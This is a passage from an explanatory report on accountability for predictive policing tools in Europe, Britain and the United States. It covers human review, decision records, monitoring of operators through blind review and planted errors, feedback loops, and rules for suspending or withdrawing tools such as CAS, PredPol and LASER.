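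Police forces have an incentive to describe their human involvement as meaningful, because the safeguards for automated decisions then no longer apply. A person may therefore have fewer rights if an officer approved their score in ten seconds than if no officer saw it. Which rights apply depends largely on whether the force can prove what the officer did.

The same Act reduced one kind of evidence by ending the requirement that officers log their reason for looking up or disclosing personal data. The government expected this change to save 1.5 million hours of police time a year. Article 25 of the EU directive still requires police logs to make it possible to establish that reason.

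In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered live facial recognition in which an officer checked each match before anyone acted on it. The court held that this check did not satisfy the force's duty to consider discrimination, because people also make mistakes. It accepted that the supplier might have commercial reasons for keeping details of its software confidential, but held that the force still had to investigate possible bias itself. The same duty applies to predictive policing software, whether it maps areas or scores people.

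British police chiefs adopted a covenant on AI in 2023. It commits forces to using AI in a way that is lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust, but a member of the public cannot sue a force for breaking it. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards in England and Wales, also publishes guidance on data-driven technologies. Officers must have regard to this guidance but can depart from it for a good reason. In its January 2026 white paper on police reform, the government promised a public register of police AI tools. Each force still decides who reviews a tool's output, what reviewers must see and how much they write down.

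### The United States: rules for some agencies

American federal policy on AI binds federal agencies but not the local police who make most stops. A White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, gave agencies a year to introduce minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, an impact assessment, staff training, human oversight and a way to appeal. Law enforcement tools that produce risk assessments of individuals are presumed to be high-impact. Senior officials can waive the practices in writing, and the memorandum excludes national security systems. If a Border Patrol algorithm flags a car and a sheriff's deputy pulls the driver over, the memorandum could in principle apply to the algorithm but not to the deputy.

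States and cities fill some of the gap. Watford (2026) reports in *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* that legislatures and police departments are still developing their rules. A December 2025 executive order directed federal officials to challenge some state AI laws and to draft a national law, but it excluded states' own use of AI from that national law.

Since January 2026, California has required police to disclose when AI helped to write a report. The officer must sign the report to confirm that they have reviewed it and that its facts are true. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the tool and what footage it processed. A defence lawyer can compare the AI draft with the officer's final report. The law does not cover maps or risk scores.

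In Detroit, a 2024 court settlement bars police from arresting someone solely because of a facial recognition result. It also bars an arrest based on a photo line-up that directly follows such a search, since a witness may pick out a lookalike the software found. Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing altogether over concerns about civil liberties and racial discrimination, according to *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* (Adensamer and Klausner, 2021). A police department without such a rule must set its own limits within constitutional law.

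### More than a signature

According to FPF, the Dutch data protection authority expects human intervention to contribute to the decision and not just be symbolic. To contribute, the reviewer needs the information, skill, time and authority to change the result. A court or regulator also needs evidence that the reviewer used them.

Override records provide some of that evidence. If a tool is wrong in 5% of cases and a competent reviewer would notice half of its mistakes, the reviewer should override about 25 of every 1,000 outputs. If the records contain no overrides, then almost certainly either the reviewer is not reviewing the outputs properly or the tool is much more accurate than assumed.

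The record must also name the person who actually did the review. At the Dutch station that used CAS, intelligence officers chose the patrol locations, and managers approved the plan with very little meaningful involvement. A check of the managers' approval alone would have missed the intelligence officers' role.

### A decision record

The logs required by European law leave out much of what a later reviewer would need. The AI Act's automatic logs show what the system did, and the police directive's logs show who consulted the data. Neither shows what the operator thought before seeing the output or why they followed it. A usable record should let someone who was not there reconstruct the decision. Here is an invented example for a score that predicts burglary arrests:

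| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Operator and date | P. Marsh, analyst, 5 October 2026 |
| Operator's own view | 09:10, before opening the score: fairly low risk. Two burglary arrests this summer, none since |
| Output and version | 8% chance of a burglary arrest within 28 days; average on the list 2%. Model 3.2, data to 2 October |
| Information seen | Main reasons for the score, both arrest reports, custody record. Probation notes requested but not received |
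| Decision and reasons | 09:40: override, no home visit. The arrest on 14 August was mistaken identity. Police released him and charged another man, but the model still counts the arrest |
| Who could reverse it | Sergeant L. Obi, who read the record at 10:15 and agreed |
| Action | Marsh reported the error on 5 October. The data team corrected it on 9 October and the score fell to 3% |
| Outcome | No burglary arrest by 2 November |

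The reason recorded for the override is much better evidence than the outcome, because anyone can check who was charged after the August arrest. The outcome does not prove that Marsh was right, since most people with a correct score of 8% would have had no burglary arrest either. The entry about the missing probation notes stops later readers from assuming that Marsh had seen them.

The software should hide the score until the operator has typed their own view. It can fill in the version, date and time automatically, so the operator only has to write perhaps four sentences.

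The European minimum of six months is too short a time to keep such a record. Sheriff's deputies stopped Alek Schott in Texas in 2022, and the jury's verdict in his lawsuit came several years later. A force that kept its logs for only six months would probably have deleted them long before a similar case reached trial. It would be better to keep a record until the time limit for legal claims has passed, and longer if someone has filed a claim. Keeping it longer reduces privacy, because it preserves suspicions about people who did nothing wrong, so the force should exclude it from ordinary searches and the model's training data.

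### Who can answer for an error

People can reasonably answer only for what they were able to know and change. This usually divides responsibility among several of them.

| Who | What they control | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its tests and its instructions | False claims about accuracy, known faults it did not disclose |
| Intelligence officer | Which outputs go forward, and with what explanation | Leaving out a warning, adding a name without evidence |
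| Supervisor | Orders, workload and the type of response | Ordering a stop on a score alone, punishing a reasonable override |
| Patrol officer | What happens on the spot | Ignoring contrary evidence, inventing a reason for a stop |
| Force | The purchase, training, staffing and rules | Buying an untested tool, leaving no time for checks |

In practice, blame tends to fall on the people at the bottom of the chain. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a human operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs blame and so protects the automated system and its builders, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The patrol officer is the most exposed, because the stop has a time, a place and often a video, while the choice of a threshold two years earlier may appear only in meeting minutes.

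The law of arrest can add to this exposure. In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1996), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the arresting officer must personally have reasonable grounds for suspicion. Information from a colleague can provide them, but an order from a superior is not enough. This rule protects the public from arrests that nobody on the spot can justify. An officer who receives only a "high risk" rating from an opaque tool therefore has to justify an arrest with other information, and should not make the arrest without it.

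Adensamer and Klausner argue for more attention to organisational responsibility and to the rights of the workers who have to use these systems. They distinguish the "retail bias" of one person from the "wholesale bias" of an algorithm. In their example, a caseworker who handles 12 cases a day for 250 days a year can treat 3,000 people unfairly. If an organisation makes 300 caseworkers follow an algorithm with the same bias, it can affect 900,000 people. None of the 300 can correct the algorithm, so disciplining them individually would not remove its bias.

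If only the police force is held responsible, an officer who invented a traffic violation can avoid responsibility, and the public pays the damages. It is better for the force to be liable to the injured person and then to find out who, inside or outside the force, could have prevented the error. English law already does this in part, because section 88 of the Police Act 1996 makes the chief constable liable for officers' unlawful conduct in the course of their duties. In the United States, someone who sues a city under federal civil rights law must usually show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. A written decision to let officers act on untested scores could help to show this.

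West Midlands Police's evidence included a football match that never took place. The IOPC is right to investigate one staff member's conduct, but that conduct cannot explain the whole failure, because the force also failed to check its own evidence.

### Liberty's named person and the police objections

*Demand Limits on Police AI*, a petition launched in 2026 by the British campaign group Liberty, calls for a "named, accountable human" behind each AI-assisted decision and clear consequences for misuse. It also demands a traceable record, training for every officer who uses AI, independent testing and a regulator to enforce the rules. Anyone affected would have to be told and given enough information to challenge the decision.

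A name in the record would have helped in several of the cases above, where neither the driver nor the court could easily find out who had turned a pattern into a tip. But if the force names only the patrol officer, the rule will create the crumple zone that Elish describes. The record should name both the operator who made the decision and the senior officer who approved the tool for that use. The operator can explain the decision, and the senior officer can explain why the operator had that tool, training and amount of time.

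Police can reasonably object that these records would take too much time. At five minutes each, records for the 56 locations in a typical CAS overview would take four hours and 40 minutes. The saving that the British government expected from ending one logging duty suggests how quickly small entries add up across a police service. A force can limit the work by requiring the full record only when an output leads to action against an identifiable person, or when an operator overrides a person-based score. Five minutes of recording before a home visit is short compared with the visit itself. For a patrol map, the software could save the version and the chosen squares, and the analyst could add a sentence about the choice.

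US Customs and Border Protection has also raised the objection about secrecy, which is stronger in some cases than in others. Offenders can work around a rule once they know it, and a notice sent during an investigation may lead a suspect to destroy evidence. Neither risk justifies hiding a tool's existence, its error rate or the name of the official responsible for it, or refusing to tell a driver the reason for a stop after the case has closed.

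Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people significantly affected by a decision the right to an explanation of its main elements and of the role a high-risk system played in it. This right depends on the high-risk classification that starts in December 2027, and other laws can restrict it. The EU police directive lets police forces delay or withhold information to protect an investigation, but the person can then ask the data protection authority to check on their behalf. British law has a similar procedure. Both procedures are of limited use to someone who does not suspect that software was involved.

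When a police force records an alert, it could set a date for telling the person who was flagged. For example, it might delay notice for six months, require a senior officer to justify any extension in writing, and let an independent reviewer read the full record in the meantime. The notice could leave out the exact rule that triggered the alert and still be useful: "Software flagged your car because of its recent journeys. An analyst approved the alert on 5 October. We found no evidence of an offence. You can ask for a review or correct our records." If the person faces prosecution, the defence needs more information, and sooner. The police should give prosecutors the whole record, including any doubts the operator wrote down, so that a court can decide what must stay secret.

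## Monitoring the tool and its operators, and withdrawing the tool

A decision record helps a police force explain one decision, but the force has to look at many decisions together to find out whether the tool works. It needs to know how often the predictions are right, how the resulting patrols affect crime and residents, whether some groups bear more of the burden than others, and whether operators catch the tool's errors.

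The force needs saved outputs to measure any of this. According to the Brennan Center's *Predictive Policing Explained* (2020), the New York Police Department did not save the predictions it generated or log who created or viewed them. As a result, nobody could compare the predictions with the crimes that followed.

### Parked cars and one-minute visits

Accuracy is the easiest of these to monitor. Every few months, the force can compare predictions from the version of the tool that officers have at the time with predictions from a simple count of past crimes. The tool's effect on crime is much harder to measure because the force also has to know what the patrols did.

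The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) shows how badly monitoring can go. It covered PredPol and Operation LASER, which had a list of people and a set of zones for extra patrols. In 2018 the police recorded 138,498 hours in the LASER zones, but 51% of them came from cars that were not in service. The police argued that even an empty parked car deters crime, but three districts had each drawn a zone around a police building, and cars parked there may have accounted for up to a third of all the hours.

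Two systems recorded patrol time for PredPol, and neither gave consistently higher totals. The first recorded 3,877 hours in the Devonshire district and the second 901, but in Harbor the first recorded nine hours and the second 373. The inspector general did not try to relate such figures to crime in any detail. Violent crime fell by 5% in the LASER zones and by 4% elsewhere in the same districts. The zones did better than their surroundings in seven of 13 districts and the same or worse in six, which is close to what chance would produce.

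The review also describes an earlier field trial in which patrols that followed PredPol reduced expected crime by 7.4%, twice the reduction from patrols that followed analysts. A trial is better evidence than a comparison of two years, but its result applies only if officers still patrol as they did in the trial. In January 2019, 74% of visits to PredPol locations lasted less than a minute, so most officers were probably driving past. The Plainfield police never used PredPol to direct patrols, and Captain David Guarino told The Markup that they got rid of it for that reason. Forces should measure whether officers use the tool before measuring its effect on crime.

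Short visits also limit the effect on residents, which a police force can track through stops, searches, complaints and uses of force. Among the 637 people in the LASER database, the Los Angeles inspector general found one complaint and one use of force that appeared to result from the programme. This is only mildly reassuring, because the staff could not tell whether about half of the recorded activity was related to LASER.

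Comparisons between groups depend on the benchmark. About 31% of the people on the active LASER list were black, compared with 34% of those arrested for serious violent crime. The list looks proportionate if arrests fairly reflect who commits violence, but these figures cannot be used to check that assumption. The Markup's *Crime prediction software promised to be free of biases* (2021) compared neighbourhoods instead, using more than 5.9 million PredPol predictions. Those with few predictions tended to be whiter and better off, and many went years without one.

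Real differences in crime may explain part of that gap, and differences in reporting may explain some of the rest. The Markup cites a 2012 federal report which found that black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report a crime. A model trained on reports could therefore exaggerate the difference in crime between neighbourhoods even if every officer behaved fairly. It would help to publish, for each group, the number of stops that followed a prediction and the share that found evidence of a crime. If stops of one group find evidence much less often, the police are probably stopping its members on weaker grounds.

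### Three ways to accept 950 outputs

Many forces could easily report how often operators accept the tool's outputs, but this figure reveals very little about whether they catch errors. Here are three invented tools, each with 1,000 outputs:

| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the tool makes | 50 | 300 | 50 |
| Errors operators catch | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Errors operators accept | 0 | 250 | 50 |
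| Correct outputs operators reject | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Outputs accepted | 950 | 950 | 950 |

The operators of tools A, B and C all accept 95% of outputs, the same rate as the Spanish officers who used VioGén, but they differ in how well they catch errors. Tool A's operators make no mistakes, tool B's miss five errors in six, and tool C's would do better if they never overrode the tool. A manager who responds to the acceptance rate by setting a target for overrides will make matters worse, because operators can meet the target by rejecting outputs at random.

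### Blind review and planted errors

In a blind review, a second person assesses a random sample of cases without seeing the tool's output or the operator's decision. Someone then compares the reviewer's assessments with the operator's decisions and investigates any differences. The review is blind because a reviewer who could see the output would be as open to automation bias as the operator was.

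An "error" must be something the reviewer can establish, such as a burglary recorded twice, an arrest of the wrong man or a claim that no record supports. A predicted crime that never happened does not count as an error by itself.

Suppose the reviewers check 100 of the accepted outputs and all 50 overrides. They should find no errors among the accepted outputs of tool A, about 26 for tool B and about five for tool C. They should find that every override was justified for A and B, and that none was for C. At 20 minutes a case, the 150 checks would take 50 hours, which is practical once or twice a year but not every week.

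Small samples can miss rare errors. If 1% of accepted outputs are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Blind reviewers also use the same records as the operators, so both will miss a mistaken arrest that nobody corrected in the file. For a few cases, the reviewer should check the police records with a court or the victim.

Planted errors measure the operators more directly. A force that tested its analysts this way before buying the tool can keep doing so during live work by mixing faulty outputs in with the real ones. If it plants 40, the operators of tool A should catch all of them, those of tool B about seven and those of tool C none. The result also helps to estimate the number of real errors. Operators who catch seven of 40 planted errors catch 17.5% of them. If they have also caught 50 real errors, the tool has probably made about 50/0.175, or 286. This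 is close to the true figure of 300, but the estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

That condition is difficult to meet, because designers plant the faults they can think of. Unlike blind review, planted cases could also send a patrol to somebody's door on a false alert. A supervisor has to know which cases are false and stop them before they reach a patrol, and the data team has to keep them out of the crime records. For scores about people, altering a copy of a closed case is safer than inventing suspicions about someone. Tests of alerts about moving cars belong in a simulator, because a supervisor would not have time to stop a false alert.

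Operators should know that the force plants errors in the tool's output, but not when. The force also has to count how many correct outputs operators reject, in case the tests make them too cautious.

### How a feedback loop grows

Blind review and planted errors will not reveal a feedback loop, because each record in the loop can be correct. For example, two districts, North and South, might have the same amount of drug possession, an offence that police mostly discover by looking for it. By chance, the records show 55 offences in North and 45 in South. The tool ranks North first, and the force sends eight of its ten patrols there. Each patrol records two offences a month.

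After a month, the totals are 71 for North and 49 for South. North's lead has grown, so the tool ranks it first again and the patrols go back. After a year, North has 73% of the recorded offences, although actual crime has been equal in both areas throughout.

Reports from the public can weaken the loop. The table adds reported offences to those that the patrols discover:

| After 12 months | North | South | North's share |
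|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol discoveries only | 247 | 93 | 73% |
| Plus 20 reports a month from each district | 487 | 333 | 59% |
| Plus 20 reports a month from North and 10 from South | 487 | 213 | 70% |

Equal reporting removes much, but not all, of the distortion. If people in South report half as often, most of the distortion comes back.

### Eight scenarios in Baltimore

In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) tested such loops on Baltimore's crime records. They compared a version of PredPol with two ordinary hot-spot maps, one based on the past month of crime and the other on at least a year. Each method allocated officers to neighbourhoods for 300 simulated days, starting on 1 January 2019.

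Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime there. With *k* officers, the chance that at least one detected it was 1 − 0.5^*k*, or 75% for two officers and 87.5% for three. The detected crimes then entered the data for the next day's allocation. The researchers varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes (all types or only aggravated assault) and the data (only detected crimes, or also reported ones). Where reports were included, each crime had a 40% chance of being reported. The researchers ran each of the eight resulting scenarios 20 times.

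The direction of the racial disparity depended on the type of crime and the algorithm. PredPol's allocations shifted over time towards black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios when it used all crimes. With all crimes, the neighbourhoods that PredPol most often over-policed (gave a larger share of officers than of crime) were mostly white, while those that the hot-spot maps over-policed were mostly not. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average than white ones in most of the simulations.

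Semsar and colleagues' result complicates a common account of predictive policing. They contrast it with Lum and Isaac's 2016 simulation of drug crime in Oakland, which repeatedly sent police to minority and low-income neighbourhoods. The two studies are compatible because they used different cities and crimes, so a force cannot assume it knows which group its own tool will disadvantage.

PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight scenarios and had the smallest racial gap in officers per neighbourhood in five. But it distributed officers across neighbourhoods more unequally over time in all eight scenarios, while the one-month map did so in six and the long-history map in three. By the last day, the long-history map detected the most crime in six scenarios. A force that tests the tools for only a few weeks might therefore choose one it would regret after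 a year.

A simulation can show what a feedback loop would do under stated assumptions, and a force can run several tools on its own city's records without sending anyone out. The Baltimore simulation does not show what the city's police did. The researchers treated the recorded crimes as all the crimes that had happened, gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, and assumed that patrols never deter anyone. They acknowledge these limits. A 50% chance of detection also seems very high for an officer who is just somewhere in the neighbourhood, and it probably makes the loops stronger than they would be in practice.

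### Loops that one operator cannot see

An analyst who checks North's 247 drug offences will find them all genuine. The problem is the offences missing from South's records, which neither the analyst nor the officers patrolling North can see. Someone has to compare patrols and records across the whole force over many months. That job suits a central data team, with an independent reviewer who had no part in buying the tool.

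The team should record whether the public reported each offence or a patrol found it. It should also send some patrols to places that the tool ranks low. If the force in the example split its patrols equally for a month, they would find ten new offences in each district, and the ranking would look doubtful.

Person-based tools can also produce feedback loops. LASER gave people a point for each "quality police contact" in the past two years, and officers received bulletins listing people to seek out. A stop could therefore add a point that helped keep someone on the list. The police told the Los Angeles inspector general that only contacts involving a gun counted, but their documents did not define "quality police contact". Several people had 20 to 45 recorded contacts. The police later proposed dropping these points.

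The Dutch government thought CAS was fairly safe from such loops. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Mutluer (PvdA) en Van Baarle (DENK)* (2022), a record of written answers to the lower house of parliament, the justice minister said that the crime data came mainly from citizens' reports and not from police activity. This limits a loop but does not rule one out. The minister also listed drug dealing among the crimes CAS covered, and victims rarely report that. CAS also counted known suspects living near each square, according to the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, the government's public entry on the tool, and that count depends partly on where the police look for suspects.

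### How CAS ended

Warnings about CAS came years before its withdrawal. In May 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit found too little checking for bias. The minister, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, declined to suspend the tool, saying the concerns were mainly about governance and documentation, and asked the police to check again for bias. According to the minister's answers, the auditors had rated safeguards as fully effective in 23 instances, and inspectors had found the code clear in 2021. These findings concerned how carefully the police ran CAS and were not evidence that it reduced crime.

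The police used socio-economic data about areas, such as income distribution, through 2022. By the end, the model described in the Algorithm Register was simpler and based on recent incidents and known suspects nearby. Dropping the area data removed one possible source of unfairness, but using data on suspects could still create a feedback loop.

After an evaluation, the police phased CAS out from 1 December 2025. The newspaper NRC reported in February 2026 that they had done so quietly, and an MP asked whether CAS had ever had clear goals, measurable criteria for success or formal quality standards. Van Weel, by then the justice minister, replied the next month (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)*, 2026). He did not deny that CAS had lacked them. He said that the results of prevention are hard to measure and that CAS had helped several teams, but that its exact operational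 value was unclear. He added that CAS no longer met current standards and that the effort needed to repair it outweighed the benefits.

The MP also asked how many people the police had checked solely because of a high-risk area or score. Van Weel gave no number and replied that such checks always need their own legal basis. Only monitoring could have shown whether officers followed that rule.

The reason for ending CAS was sound, and would have been years earlier. By 2019 the intelligence officers at one station had stopped basing their advice on the tool, and reviewers could have discovered this by asking operators how they used it. Debrauwer and Davidson (2026) are harsher, arguing in *Politie-algoritme ‘voorspelde’ jarenlang misdaad. Zonder bewijs dat het werkte* that CAS "predicted" crime for years without proof that it worked.

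The Dutch police had withdrawn another tool, RTI-G, much faster. They had used it since 2015 to estimate whether a person would become violent. After critical reporting in August 2023, they stopped using it immediately. They had planned to re-examine its validity but, as NL Times (2023) reports, decided not to because they doubted it was useful. Erasmus School of Law's *Police cease using algorithm that predicts future violent behaviour* adds that they had never evaluated its effectiveness. In both cases, the police used the tool for years before asking whether it was worth having.

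### Two lists of people

Chicago's person-based list had similar problems on a larger scale. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020) examined models designed to predict who would shoot someone or be shot within 18 months. The police received $3.8 million in federal grants to develop them.

Everyone arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor offence, got a score, and almost 400,000 people had one in 2018. People who had been shot but never arrested had no score. The police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. The models counted arrests that never led to a conviction, so an arrest for something a person had not done could raise their score.

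The people who used the scores often misunderstood them. About 16% of the people on the list were confirmed gang members, but one district commander thought about 95% were, and an intelligence officer thought all of them were. The commander was experienced but could not correct a score that the police had never properly explained. The research organisation RAND evaluated the first version of the tool, but nobody evaluated versions two to five. When RAND published its report, the police announced that they were already using the fifth.

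The police ended the programme on 1 November 2019, a month after the grant expired. They had made no plan to continue it without the grant and had not obtained the model from the university that built it.

The model's scores remained in police records after it was switched off. They had appeared in arrest reports since 2015 and had also reached the sheriff's office, prosecutors and the mayor's office, although senior police staff told the Chicago inspector general that no outside agency had access. The inspector general recommended removing the scores from police databases, deleting references to them from orders, telling commanders that the programme had ended and cutting off outside access. The police should also check whether the methods officers used instead had any evidence behind them. A force that follows this advice should keep one sealed copy of the scores, out of operational use,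 for people who later challenge what the police did to them.

Los Angeles had a much smaller list but chose people for it just as inconsistently. Its police districts were supposed to select people by points, but of the eight districts that the Los Angeles inspector general visited, two did not use points at all and five accepted informal referrals from officers. The database included 112 people with no points. Among those with detailed scores, 44% had at most one recorded arrest for violence, although the programme was meant for violent repeat offenders. The inspectors also read the files for 101 active entries closely. Without needing to analyse an algorithm, they found people who were already in custody and people who had been arrested only for non-violent crimes.

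Human discretion caused much of the trouble here. Some districts had good local reasons for departing from the rules, but each ran its own version, so nobody could tell whether the programme worked. The police suspended the list in August 2018, seven months before the inspector general reported. In 2019 they scrapped LASER and changed PredPol, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD’s data-driven culture under scrutiny amid scandal over fake gang identifications* (2020).

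### Stopping rules

Los Angeles suspended its list during the review, whereas the Dutch police kept CAS running while they worked on its shortcomings. Suspension is the better default when a tool affects named people, because an unjustified visit or arrest is harder to reverse than a pause. A force might reasonably wait for stronger evidence before suspending a burglary map.

It should set the rules before launch, when nobody yet has a reputation or a budget to defend. The thresholds in this table are examples:

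| Evidence | Who may act | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date data, an untested update or the same fault in several outputs | Any analyst on duty | Stop using the affected outputs at once and tell the data team |
| Six or more errors in a blind sample of 100 accepted outputs, or operators miss over half the planted errors | The head of analysis or the independent reviewer | Suspend the tool until it passes a new test |
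| One group faces more stops that find nothing, and the force cannot explain why | The independent reviewer | Suspend stops and visits based on the tool |
| No clear advantage over a simple count in two yearly tests | The body that approved the purchase | Withdraw the tool |

Any such threshold will sometimes give a false alarm. If 3% of accepted outputs are wrong, a sample of 100 will contain six or more errors about one time in 12. If 10% are wrong, it will contain that many about 94% of the time. Catching a tool with a 10% error rate is worth an occasional needless pause, provided that the pause does not stop police work.

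The approval should also expire, perhaps after two years, unless the force can show a benefit. Otherwise critics have to prove that the tool fails, often without access to the data. CAS lasted ten years even though its value was never clear.

Police work can continue when a tool is withdrawn if the force has kept a simpler method in use. The Dutch police had other systems that showed which incidents had happened in a given area and period, according to a Tweede Kamer document from the 2022–2023 session. Analysts could use those records to plan patrols on the day a tool stops, as long as they still know how. A force can make sure they do by switching the tool off for one week every quarter. If it chooses the weeks at random and records where patrols went, it will also gradually learn whether the tool makes any difference.
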